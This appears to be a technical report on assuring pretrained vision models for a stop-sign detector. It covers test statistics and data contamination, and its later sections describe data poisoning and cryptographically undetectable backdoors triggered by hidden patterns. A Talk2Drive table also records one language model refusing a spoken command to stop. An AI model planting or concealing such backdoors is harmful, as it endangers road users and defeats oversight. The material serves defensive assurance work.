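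The number of pretraining images mattered most. Pretraining on as few as 25,000 images made the networks much more robust than training from scratch on the 129,000 wildlife images, while pretraining on 5,000 made almost no difference. The subject of the images mattered little. Networks pretrained on ImageNet's 600 object categories were about as robust as those pretrained on its 400 animal categories, although the task was to identify animals. For a fixed total number of images, using a quarter as many categories with four times the images in each also made no difference.

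This partly helps the integrator, because a supplier is more likely to disclose how many images it used than to release them, and a collection with few road scenes could still be a good starting point. It also supports the earlier suggestion that irrelevant pretraining images may do no harm. However, the supplier's data affected the result even though the fine-tuning data stayed the same.

The measure also averages over species and locations. A network could have excellent average robustness and still perform badly when a particular pattern appears, so the result is consistent with Salman and colleagues' finding about fences. The 95% average in SR1 can hide such failures too. Evidence that the content of the pretraining data hardly affects the average therefore only weakly supports a claim about rare combinations of rain, glare and damage.

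### When the argument holds

The experiments support a narrower argument, made separately for each operating condition. For fog, the integrator has to train all the layers on enough foggy images, including some without stop signs so that the detector cannot use fog to predict that a stop sign is present. The integrator can then reasonably claim that its own data largely determine how the detector behaves in fog.

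Nobody has established how many images are enough for a road-sign detector. Wang and Russakovsky's figures of 512 and 4,096 are for one attribute and one known bias. In Hawkins's use case, a typical class has about 970 real development images to cover all the conditions. A detector does not have to learn each combination separately, since it probably learns something about fog at dusk from foggy daylight images. Still, one image of a damaged sign in heavy rain at night is unlikely to overwrite much.

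The integrator can test this by adapting Wang and Russakovsky's comparison. It would fine-tune several detectors on the same road images, starting from different suppliers' weights and from random ones, and count the signs each detector misses in each weather condition. If the detectors perform almost equally well in fog, the starting weights probably matter little there. If they agree in clear weather but differ in heavy rain, the fine-tuning data do not determine how they behave in heavy rain, and the integrator knows to collect more images in those conditions.

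Starting one network from random weights is important because two suppliers may have used many of the same web photographs, so their models could share a fault. With a small dataset, though, that network may perform worse on all inputs, which makes the comparison less informative. The method also requires access to the pretrained weights, or a supplier that offers fine-tuning as a service.

These experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and rely mainly on convolutional networks, which are older and usually smaller than current foundation models. Wang and Russakovsky used only ResNet-50 and left larger models to future work. Salman and colleagues found that, under full fine-tuning, several other designs kept less of a planted fault than the small network used in their main experiments. An integrator should therefore repeat the comparison on the model it intends to use rather than rely on the published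 figures.

If the results are good, the safety case could include a claim such as "For each condition in the list, the fine-tuning data are sufficient to bring this version of the supplier's model to a mean average precision of 0.90." The claim covers only the listed conditions. Snow is not among the six features in DR5, so on a snowy road the detector may still depend on what it learned about snow from the supplier's photographs.

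## Arguing from tests of the finished model

An integrator could test the detector instead of arguing about its training data. Whatever photographs the supplier used, an independent team can measure how often the detector fails to find stop signs in the intended conditions, such as foggy British scenes. A test on snowy roads would measure the combined effect of what the detector learned about snow from the supplier's images and the integrator's. This approach also works for a sealed camera unit, which the integrator can't fine-tune.

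### Stage 5 of AMLAS

AMLAS already relies on tests for its most direct evidence. In stage 5, model verification, a team checks the finished model against each safety requirement and then uses the results to complete this argument:

```
G5.1  The model satisfies the safety requirement.
  │
 S5.1  Argue over the verification approach.
  │
  ├── G5.2  Verification is independent of development.
  │
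  ├── G5.3  The model satisfies the requirement on the test data.
  │     ├── G5.5  The test results show this.
  │     ├── G5.6  The test platform is enough like the real one.
  │     └── G5.9  The test data are sufficient to verify the intent
  │               of the requirement in the operating context.
  │
  └── G5.4  Formal verification demonstrates the stated properties.
        ├── G5.7  The proofs hold for the model.
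        └── G5.8  The formal model is enough like the real model
                  and its environment.
```

A good score supports G5.5 even if the images were easy, so the argument depends heavily on G5.9. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues add images at the extremes of each listed condition. They also ask experts which combinations of conditions have caused trouble for human drivers or earlier autonomous vehicles. If there are no real photographs of a combination, they alter existing ones.

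The formal branch could use DeepCert, a tool that combines a mathematical model of fog with the neural network. For each image in the verification set, it can prove that no fog below a certain level will change the network's classification, which no finite set of test images could do. The proof applies only to those images, and only if the mathematical fog resembles real fog. DeepCert also requires the network's weights, so an integrator with only an interface to the network has to rely on tests.

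None of these claims is about pretraining data, so the integrator can attempt all of stage 5 itself. For G5.2, however, it can hide its test images from its own developers but not from the supplier.

### Moving the coverage claim to the test set

AMLAS allows the verification data to be incomplete and unbalanced. This is reasonable if the development data have to cover every viable combination. An integrator that drops the claim about development data removes the only requirement for complete coverage. Its stage 5 argument could then look finished even though none of its datasets had to include a damaged sign in heavy rain at night.

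The integrator should therefore write a completeness requirement for the verification data and argue for it under G5.9. Copying DR5 would not be enough, because a single image of each combination would arguably satisfy it, and one successful test gives almost no information about how often the detector fails in that combination.

### The number of tests

Suppose the detector misses a sign with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the miss rate is below p, the integrator needs enough tests that a detector with a miss rate of p would probably have failed at least one of them:

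(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the zero-failure rule. The inequality reverses because ln(1 − p) is negative:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the integrator needs 59 tests without a miss, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4.

| Miss rate to rule out | Tests needed without a miss, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
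| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

For a small limit p on the miss rate, the number of tests needed is close to 3/p, so a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests. The 95% means that a detector with a miss rate at or above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that the miss rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit.

The rule fits SR1 best, because SR1 counts the frames in which the detector finds the sign. Mean average precision, the measure in MLR1, has no simple pass or fail for each image, so it needs a different calculation.

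The integrator can easily collect 59 images if the claim is only about average performance. To support the same claim for each of the 1,728 combinations of conditions, the integrator would need 1,728 × 59 = 101,952 images. That is almost twice the 52,000 real images in Hawkins's use case, which cover 43 classes of sign.

Many good detectors would also fail. One with a true miss rate of 1%, five times better than required, would pass a single set of 59 tests with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%. If its miss rate were 1% everywhere, it would fail in about 770 of the 1,728 combinations. The integrator can reduce these false alarms by allowing a few misses, but then it needs more images to keep the same confidence:

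| Misses allowed per combination | Images per combination | Total images | Chance that a detector with a 1% miss rate passes one combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 101,952 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 160,704 | 76% |
| 4 | 181 | 312,768 | 96% |

Retesting the failed combinations with new images until they pass makes a false pass more likely. A detector with a 5% miss rate has about a 5% chance of passing each attempt, so it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The integrator therefore has to fix the number of attempts in advance or count the results of all of them together.

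Testing every combination separately may be excessive. The six conditions in the robustness requirement have at most four levels each, so 4 × 59 = 236 well-chosen images could show every level at least 59 times. This would support a claim about heavy rain averaged over the other conditions in those images, but it could easily miss a fault that appears only when a damaged sign, heavy rain and darkness occur together. The integrator would have to argue that such faults are unlikely, which is harder without knowing what data the network was trained on.

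### Why video frames do not count separately

At 30 mph, a car takes about six seconds to cover the last 80 metres to a stop sign, so a camera running at 30 frames per second captures about 180 images of the same sign. These images count as far fewer than 180 independent tests, because the sign, weather, camera and background stay almost the same and missed detections tend to cluster.

Survey statisticians use a standard formula to estimate how many independent samples a group of similar ones is worth. For m frames whose results have an average correlation of ρ with each other, the effective number is:

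m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 180 frames and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 180 / 90.5, or about two. Recording at 60 frames per second would hardly change the answer, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the integrator would have to estimate the correlation from its own results.

The approach to a sign is therefore a better unit to count than the frame. SR1 still limits missed frames, but the integrator should calculate its confidence from the number of separate approaches. Approaches may not be fully independent if they come from the same junction or the same foggy afternoon. Adding different artificial rain to 59 copies of one photograph doesn't make them independent either, since they all show the same sign and depend on the same rain simulator. On this stricter count, the 101,952 images become roughly 101,952 separate approaches to stop signs.

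### Difficult tests and ordinary driving

A test set full of difficult images is good for finding faults, but a detector's average miss rate on it does not predict the miss rate on the road. Suppose a detector misses 1% of signs in clear weather and 20% in fog, and 2% of the signs it approaches on the road are in fog. Its miss rate on the road would be 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%. On a test set in which half the images are foggy, it would be 10.5%.

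The operational profile is how often each situation arises in use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that a statistical claim about failures in use requires tests selected at random from this profile. The profile has to be accurate, and so does the method of deciding whether each test passed, which for the detector requires correct labels. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warn that engineers cannot measure a conventional program's reliability in one environment and use the result to predict it in another. Likewise, a detector's test record from German roads could not be used to predict its reliability in Britain.

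Random selection requires many tests to cover rare conditions. If a combination occurs in one approach out of 10,000, the integrator would need about 590,000 random approaches to collect 59 examples of it. Testing each condition separately and weighting the results by how often the condition occurs, as in the fog example, takes fewer tests. The integrator can record those frequencies with its own vehicles, so this part of the argument does not depend on the supplier. The list of conditions must be complete, however, because an unlisted condition will have no weight and no tests.

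### Thirty commands for Talk2Drive

The Talk2Drive experiment by Feakins and colleagues illustrates how much a small test can establish. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, transcribed each spoken command, and a language model then chose a script to control the vehicle. Of the 30 commands, ten concerned motorway driving, ten junctions and ten parking. The researchers measured the delay from speech to script and compared each choice with that of a simple keyword rule.

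| Language model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Choices that matched the keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT 5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the language model alone | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

At 30 mph, a car travels about 25 metres in 1.8 seconds and about 1.4 kilometres in 105 seconds, so even the fastest model was slow to handle an instruction to stop, and the slowest was too slow to be of any use. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to stop when told "Stop here please", an instruction the other three models handled correctly.

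The last column is harder to interpret. Feakins and colleagues use the keyword rule only for comparison, not as the correct answer, and for "Please speed up" the rule selects a change to the left lane. All four models made the same choice, so each matched the rule on a command the rule arguably got wrong. The live speech also introduced differences between the runs. In the Claude Opus 4.5 run, Whisper returned an empty transcript for an instruction to slow down and move right, and the system chose to move left. This result is dangerous for the whole system, but it is not clear evidence about the language model.

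Thirty commands were enough to expose these failures, and one refusal disproves the claim that the model always obeys an instruction to stop. Handling all 30 correctly would have been much less informative, because the zero-failure rule would then support only a claim that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. The rule also requires a random sample of what drivers say, but the researchers chose the commands to cover a range of intentions. To support a rate below 0.1%, they would have needed 2,995 randomly sampled commands without a failure.

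An engineer can list the conditions that a set of stop-sign images must cover, but a driver can phrase a request to stop in countless ways. An integrator would therefore find it much harder to write a completeness requirement for Talk2Drive's test set.

### Very low failure rates

SR1 allows a miss in one frame out of 20, which is a modest requirement by the standards of safety engineering. The vehicle as a whole has to fail much less often, so the number of tests that is enough for the component may be far too small to support a claim about missed junctions or deaths.

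Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target for self-driving cars of at most one death per billion miles, about a tenth of the rate for human drivers in the United States. Under the zero-failure rule, the cars would have to drive about three billion miles without a death to support that figure at 95% confidence. For airliners, the usual target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test flight software to a similar level, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, a single failure would take an expected 114 years to appear.

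In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assured a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. They use the term "Approval Trap" for building the vehicle first and then trying to prove its safety by test driving alone. In a simplified example, they would need about 100,000 successful stops to support a failure probability of about one in 100,000, unless they could also rely on the system's design. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, nevertheless recommends statistical testing of software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate this way.

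A stop-sign detector can be tested faster than flight software. Butler and Finelli found that test times fall sharply for a system that receives few inputs in use but can process test inputs quickly. They set this case aside because flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second. A car meets stop signs far less often, and the integrator can replay recorded images. At a tenth of a second each, 300,000 images would take about eight hours to process.

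Collecting and labelling the images would take much longer. If one camera car recorded 100 new approaches to stop signs each day, it would take more than eight years to record 300,000, although 20 cars could do it in about five months. A large manufacturer could therefore support the claim that the average miss rate is below 0.001% per approach, if the detector is that good. Supporting the same claim for each of the 1,728 combinations would take more than 500 million approaches.

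Repairs add to the testing required. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The faults that occurred most often appeared first, and each later repair brought a smaller improvement. They also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without a failure can give confidence in the repair.

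Test results are harder to carry over to a new version of a neural network than to a new version of a conventional program. A programmer can often change one line of code and explain why the rest of the program is unaffected. Retraining a detector on more sunlit images could change its response to every image, so strictly speaking the count of successful tests goes back to zero. The count also resets when a supplier replaces its model, and an integrator that uses the model through an interface may have no say in when this happens.

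### Adding evidence from before the tests

The zero-failure rule does not use anything known about the detector before the first test. Bayesian methods start from a prior belief and update it with the test results, so they could reduce the number of tests needed if the integrator has good reasons for its prior.

Littlewood and Strigini model a program that fails at an unknown constant rate. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours without one is:

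((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

The numbers a and b describe the prior. When a = 1, the prior is equivalent to b hours of successful running before the tests began. If there is no prior evidence, b is zero and the formula becomes t₀ / (t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure then has an even chance of running for another 1,000.

Suppose the engineers want an even chance of a million hours without a failure, but can test for only 1,000 hours. With a = 1, b + 1,000 has to equal a million, so 999,000 of the hours have to come from the prior, which means the engineers must have been nearly convinced before they started testing. Littlewood and Strigini use this case to show that strong claims need strong prior beliefs. They also find that combining several kinds of evidence, such as a successful development method and a long test, improves the result only slightly.

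Bloomfield and Rushby are more optimistic about conventional systems. If examination of the design and construction gives engineers 95% confidence that a system has no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Without that confidence, the chance would be only 1/11, or about 9%, under Littlewood and Strigini's formula. Manufacturers can also start with a small fleet. The tests then have to support only the first year of operation, and experience from that year helps to support the next.

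This result doesn't apply to a pretrained detector. It depends on confidence that the system has no faults, which comes from a thorough understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning. A requirement that allows misses in 5% of frames also presupposes that the detector has faults, so 95% confidence that it has none would make no sense. Any prior for the detector therefore has to be about how often it fails.

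*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for estimating the probability that a trained network misclassifies a random input from its operational profile. The analyst estimates the proportion of inputs the model misclassifies in each of many small regions, then weights each region by how often such inputs occur in use. Some of the same researchers had already developed a Bayesian method for combining prior knowledge about components with road-test results, but had not explained where to get that knowledge. The paper presents the new estimate as a source for it. Dong and colleagues tried the method on benchmark datasets, simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

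This is promising for an integrator because the method works with any type of already-trained model. The integrator can measure the operational profile itself and estimate the error rates by running the model on many slightly altered images, without the supplier's photographs. But the results apply only to images close to the ones it starts from. Thousands of slightly altered copies of a photograph of a sign in clear weather will not include one of the sign in snow. As Paterson and colleagues note, such measures of local robustness can lose the real-world meaning that matters for safety. The integrator must also avoid counting the same images as both prior evidence and new tests.

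The supplier's record may also provide evidence. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1) / (n + 2). For a supplier whose last five models all met their requirements, this is 6/7, or about 86%. That is too weak to replace many tests, and it assumes that the earlier products were similar to the new one. Success with photo search, for example, would be little evidence that the supplier's next model can recognise road signs.

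The fine-tuning data can also contribute in the conditions they cover well, especially if detectors with different starting weights perform equally there. They may leave out a condition like snow, and the integrator cannot see the rest of the development data, where it would normally look for a reason to expect good performance. Even an organisation with complete records would struggle to turn them into a value for b, but it could show an assessor the snowy images and argue for a modest figure. An integrator that knows nothing about the supplier's images, and has no other evidence about snow, should set b to zero for snow and collect all the tests that the zero-failure rule requires.

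## Contaminated test data and planted behaviour

The zero-failure rule assumes that every test image is new to the detector and that the tests resemble the conditions in which it will be used on the road. Unknown pretraining data can break both assumptions. The supplier's photographs may include some of the test images, in which case a good score partly reflects memorization. The model may also have learned from those photographs to respond to a rare pattern that no test contains.

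### Independence from the supplier

Paterson and colleagues say verification must be independent of development (claim G5.2) to prevent data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the training process. If the verification team downloads public photographs of foggy British junctions, the supplier may have collected the same photographs years earlier, so hiding them from the integrator's own developers is not enough. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test examples, or near copies of them, in the training data.

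Suppose a detector has memorised 30 of the 59 images in a test set and misses 5% of signs in new images. It will pass all 59 tests with probability 0.95²⁹, or about 23%, although the integrator meant to limit that probability to 5%. The stated confidence of 95% is then about 77%. Contamination is probably most common in images of rare conditions, because a team that lacks pictures of damaged signs in heavy rain is likely to look for them on the web, where the supplier also looked.

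### How much contamination inflates scores

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two fine-tuned versions of the same language model. The version fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six tests, mostly of mathematics. The version fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the tests averaged 53.3%. On one test, the contaminated version scored 44.5%, compared with 37.5% for a model fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples.

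In that case the test questions entered during fine-tuning. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models pretrained on data that included varying numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies and the size of the model, and improved sharply at around 100 copies. A test photograph that appears once in a supplier's collection may therefore do little harm, but a popular one could appear many times.

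A higher score might reflect real learning, since test questions are also useful training data. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compares contaminated and clean models on both the leaked test and a related test that had not leaked. Supervised fine-tuning widened the gap between the models only on the leaked test, so the extra gain mostly did not reflect real learning. Reinforcement learning turned some of the contamination into broader improvement. A stop-sign detector normally learns by supervised training, so the supervised fine-tuning result is more relevant to it.

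Researchers have also found direct evidence of contamination in image collections. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) searched for images shared among seven popular datasets, including ImageNet and LAION, a web collection of about 400 million images. Every test set they analysed had some images in the pretraining collections. Identical copies mostly made up less than 3% of a test set and near-identical copies up to 7%, and the two together reached at most about 10%. Both kinds usually raised test scores, although scores sometimes fell when the training and test labels disagreed.

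### Searching the training data for copies

The standard check for text looks for runs of words that a test question shares with the training data. The result can depend on how long a run must be to count. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports that a small language model's developers tested whether overlap had raised its scores. On one reading-comprehension test, they found a significant effect when they counted matches of 13 tokens (words or parts of words), but not when they required 20. The check can also miss reworded questions, because they share few long runs with the originals. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), fairly small amounts of verbatim or rephrased test data can inflate a language model's score.

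The equivalent check for images converts each one into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Ramos and colleagues counted pairs with a similarity of at least 0.95 as leaks. In a trial with known copies, this threshold detected every unaltered copy with almost no false alarms, but only 16% of copies that the researchers had cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered. Their leakage rates are therefore probably underestimates. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024), which uses a different similarity measure and a threshold of 0.9, reports an 84% overlap between one test set and one training set. Rates that differ this widely are hard to interpret without the threshold and the names of the datasets.

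Both checks require the training data. *FineVision* (2025), which describes an open training collection, compares the collection's images with those in 66 public test sets, but does not treat a match as definite proof of contamination. An integrator that uses ResNet-50 could do the same with ImageNet. If the training collection were undisclosed, the integrator would have to give the supplier its test images and ask the supplier to run the search.

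### Guessing from the model's outputs

Membership inference tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on their training examples, but they also make small errors on easy examples they have never seen. The stronger methods distinguish these cases by training reference models, some with the example and some without it, and checking which group the target model resembles.

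Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the method scores a random training example higher than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested one of the strongest methods on language models with up to a billion parameters. With 128 reference models for each attack, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models that had seen each training example once, as is common in large training runs. In a smaller model that went through half as much data twice, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

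Simpler methods need no reference models, but *EL-MIA* (2025) shows that several do little better than chance on small language models. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results for fine-tuned models, as does *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) for diffusion language models.

| Source | Models attacked | AUC | Training examples found |
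|---|---|---|---|
| *EL-MIA* | Small language models | 0.51–0.59 | 5–8%, with 5% false alarms |
| Hayes and colleagues | Language models that saw each example once | 0.55–0.70 | Varies with model size |
| *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks* | Fine-tuned language models | 0.83 on average | 20% on one dataset, with 1% false alarms |
| *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* | Diffusion language models | 0.88 on average | 15–40%, with 1% false alarms |

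Even the better rates are not good enough to clean a test set. Suppose 300 of an integrator's 10,000 verification images were in the supplier's data, and a method finds 20% of them with 1% false alarms. It would correctly flag 60 images, miss the other 240, and wrongly flag 97 of the 9,700 clean ones. The strong method that Hayes and colleagues used is also impractical for an integrator, which would have to train many models like the supplier's on similar data.

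Methods for images have problems of their own. One in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (2025) has a model describe the same picture repeatedly and treats similar answers as a sign that the picture was in the training data. It can distinguish sets of training images from sets of unseen ones, but it doesn't work on models that can't write descriptions, such as a stop-sign detector. *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports good results on a model with a frozen image encoder from an earlier model, CLIP. The method worked slightly better on the encoder's output alone, which suggests that CLIP may already have been trained on the pictures. A good detection rate can therefore be hard to interpret when a model contains parts from several suppliers.

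In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) checked four detection methods using BLIP-2 as a control, because this older non-medical model was very unlikely to have trained on the medical tests. Two of the methods flagged it, so the researchers rejected both as stand-alone evidence. A third method flagged test scans that closely resembled published ones. The researchers inspected the 20 most strictly flagged scans by hand and found similar views of different patients, with at most one possible duplicate. Photographs of stop signs could cause the same false alarms, since many show a similar sign beside a similar road. An integrator that tries membership inference should also run it on a control model, ideally one released before the test photographs existed.

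### New images that nobody else has seen

Preventing contamination is more reliable than detecting it. The integrator chooses the model version it will use, photographs stop signs after that version's release, and keeps the images private. Ramos and colleagues report supporting evidence from CLIP's developers, who found substantial overlap between their training data and most of their test sets, up to 21.5%. The exceptions were sets of computer-generated images and sets created after CLIP's training data ended.

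A finished model cannot have trained on photographs taken after its release. Older images are also safe to test with if they have never left the integrator's control, but this is harder to show because the integrator needs records of everyone who had access to them. Public images are still useful, because a detector that misses a sign in a picture it may have trained on has a fault, even though a success on the same picture would prove little.

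The remedy has several gaps:

- **Near duplicates.** A new photograph of a junction that already appears in thousands of web images may show the same sign against the same background. The integrator can reduce this problem by choosing recently installed signs and little-photographed roads. Adding artificial fog to a public photograph does not make it new.
- **Model updates.** A supplier may train its next version on data that it gathered after the integrator's tests. If the integrator tested the model through an interface, those data could include the test images themselves, unless the contract forbids the supplier to keep them. AMLAS requires assurance for each updated deployment, and without such a guarantee the integrator needs new images each time.
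- **Missing seasons.** Images from the first summer after a release will not include snow. Collecting a full year of weather could take longer than the supplier's interval between versions.

The integrator should also be careful when comparing scores on old and new images. Hayes and colleagues warn that newer data can differ from older data in ways unrelated to whether they were used in training, and that these differences have made some methods for detecting training data look better than they are. If a detector scores 97% on old public photographs and 92% on new private ones, the drop might come from contamination or from worse weather in the new photographs. The integrator can use the 92% score in the safety case without knowing the cause of the drop.

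### Behaviour that appears only on a trigger

Testing the detector on private images measures how it performs in ordinary driving, but gives little evidence of whether it has a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a detector might find every normal stop sign but miss any with a certain small pattern on it.

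If the trigger appeared on one approach in a million, 300,000 random approaches would have only about a 26% chance of including it at least once. A deliberate trigger is even harder to find, because it may appear on no road during testing and on many roads afterwards. The attacker would then choose when to change the operational profile, on which statistical testing depends. The integrator also cannot try every possible trigger, since a black-and-white pattern of 20 by 20 squares has 2⁴⁰⁰ versions, or about 10¹²⁰.

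### Poisoned data and honest suppliers

A supplier can pass on a backdoor without knowing it. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training examples, for instance by editing web pages that a supplier later collects. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

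The study assumes only that an outsider can alter a fixed number of training examples, so it applies to honest suppliers that collect data from the web. It covers narrow behaviours, such as producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether any would survive the full training suppliers normally give a model before release.

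The experiments included no vision models, so 250 is not an estimate of how many photographs an attacker would need. Still, the finding means that an integrator cannot assume a few bad images are harmless in a collection of billions. Fine-tuning on clean road images may weaken a backdoor, but the inherited reaction to chain-link patterns survived fine-tuning on images without fences. A backdoor could survive in the same way, because the integrator's data would not contain its secret trigger.

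An honest supplier may also have started from another organisation's weights. Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, traced at least four published medical models to PLIP, an image-and-text model whose training data may have included illegal images. The later developers inherited this content problem in the same way they would have inherited a backdoor.

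### Backdoors from a malicious supplier

A supplier planting a backdoor has more options than an outsider. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some such backdoors are undetectable in practice. Its first construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. Finding such an input without the key would mean breaking the signature scheme, so the usual tests would not detect the backdoor.

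| What the inspector has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to run the model on any input | Any classifier | Some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse |
| All the weights and the training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random features | Certain mathematical problems are infeasible to solve |

The first result covers image classifiers, including one inside a sealed camera unit, but someone who examined the network's structure might notice the added signature check. Under the second result, even examining the network would not reveal the backdoor, but the proof does not cover ResNet-50, which is far deeper than the networks it applies to. The second result still matters for arguments from data, because the supplier can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A complete and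 truthful account of the training data would then not reveal the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training. They suggest averaging the model's answers over several noisy copies of each input, which can block a trigger if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, but too much noise would also hide real signs. Both constructions rely on small, precise changes to the input, which are easier to make in a digital file than on a metal sign that a moving camera records through rain. The proofs therefore do not show that a roadside attack would work.

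Backdoors from poisoned data are less well protected. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the secret condition enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. A defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the condition, essentially by repeating the attacker's training. The proof does not depend on the type of network, but the experiments cover only language models. However, an integrator is unlikely to have examples of a trigger it does not know exists, and Kaneko treats detecting a backdoor as a separate problem from reconstructing one.

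A planted trigger adds little danger at a single junction, because anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover or remove the sign. The risk is greater across a fleet, because every car running the same model could respond to the same pattern while human drivers noticed nothing unusual. Random tests cannot bound that risk. The integrator should therefore limit its statistical claim to ordinary driving and address deliberate triggers in a security analysis that states any trust in the supplier as an assumption.

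## How rules for bought-in software apply to a pretrained model

Carmakers and medical-device makers have long installed software, such as operating systems and databases, that other companies wrote without cars or medical devices in mind. Safety standards offer four main ways to justify using such a component, each using other evidence in place of control over its development. Three come from ISO 26262 and the fourth from IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software.

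### Building to assumed requirements

A microcontroller supplier often doesn't know which car its component will go into. ISO 26262 lets the supplier develop it as a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements and conditions of use, develops the component to meet them, and passes the assumptions on with it. The integrator then compares each assumption with its own requirements. Where they differ, the integrator has to change the component, change the vehicle, or show that the difference is harmless.

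Suppose a supplier sells a complete stop-sign detector on this basis. The comparison might look like this:

| Subject | Supplier's assumption | Integrator's requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 95% of frames within 60 metres | 95% of frames within 80 metres | Gap |
| False detections | Below 0.5% in each frame | Below 1% in each frame | Met |
| Rain | None to medium | None to high | Gap |

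The integrator can work on both gaps. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, a car needs about 45 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 80 metres from 40 mph, so a range of 60 metres might be enough if the function operates only on 30 mph roads. The integrator could also switch the function off in heavy rain. If the supplier followed ISO/PAS 8800 as well, it would have derived its dataset requirements from the assumed safety requirements, so a full data argument would exist, but the supplier would hold it.

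For a general vision model, the supplier's column is empty. The supplier may report accuracy on a public set of photographs, but that is not a safety requirement. The integrator cannot fill in the column afterwards because the assumptions are supposed to guide development, and the model is already trained.

Ullrich and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes the supplier's validation results obsolete. This would be a problem even for the purpose-built detector, so this route suits a detector that the supplier made for roads and the integrator installs unchanged.

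### Qualifying software that already exists

ISO 26262 also lets an integrator qualify an existing software component that was not developed to the standard. The integrator needs a specification of what the component does, including its known errors and how it responds to faulty inputs. The integrator also needs tests showing that the component meets the specification, and reasons to think that it suits the new use. The qualification covers only the version tested.

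This works well for a routine that calculates stopping distance from speed. Engineers can write down the formula, test the routine at zero, at top speed and just beyond, and expect sensible answers in between. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains that such testing assumes engineers can identify the boundary values and predict the behaviour between them. Both assumptions may be wrong for a neural network, which can fail far from any boundary an engineer would expect. For example, a detector could find a sign in light and thick fog but miss it in medium fog.

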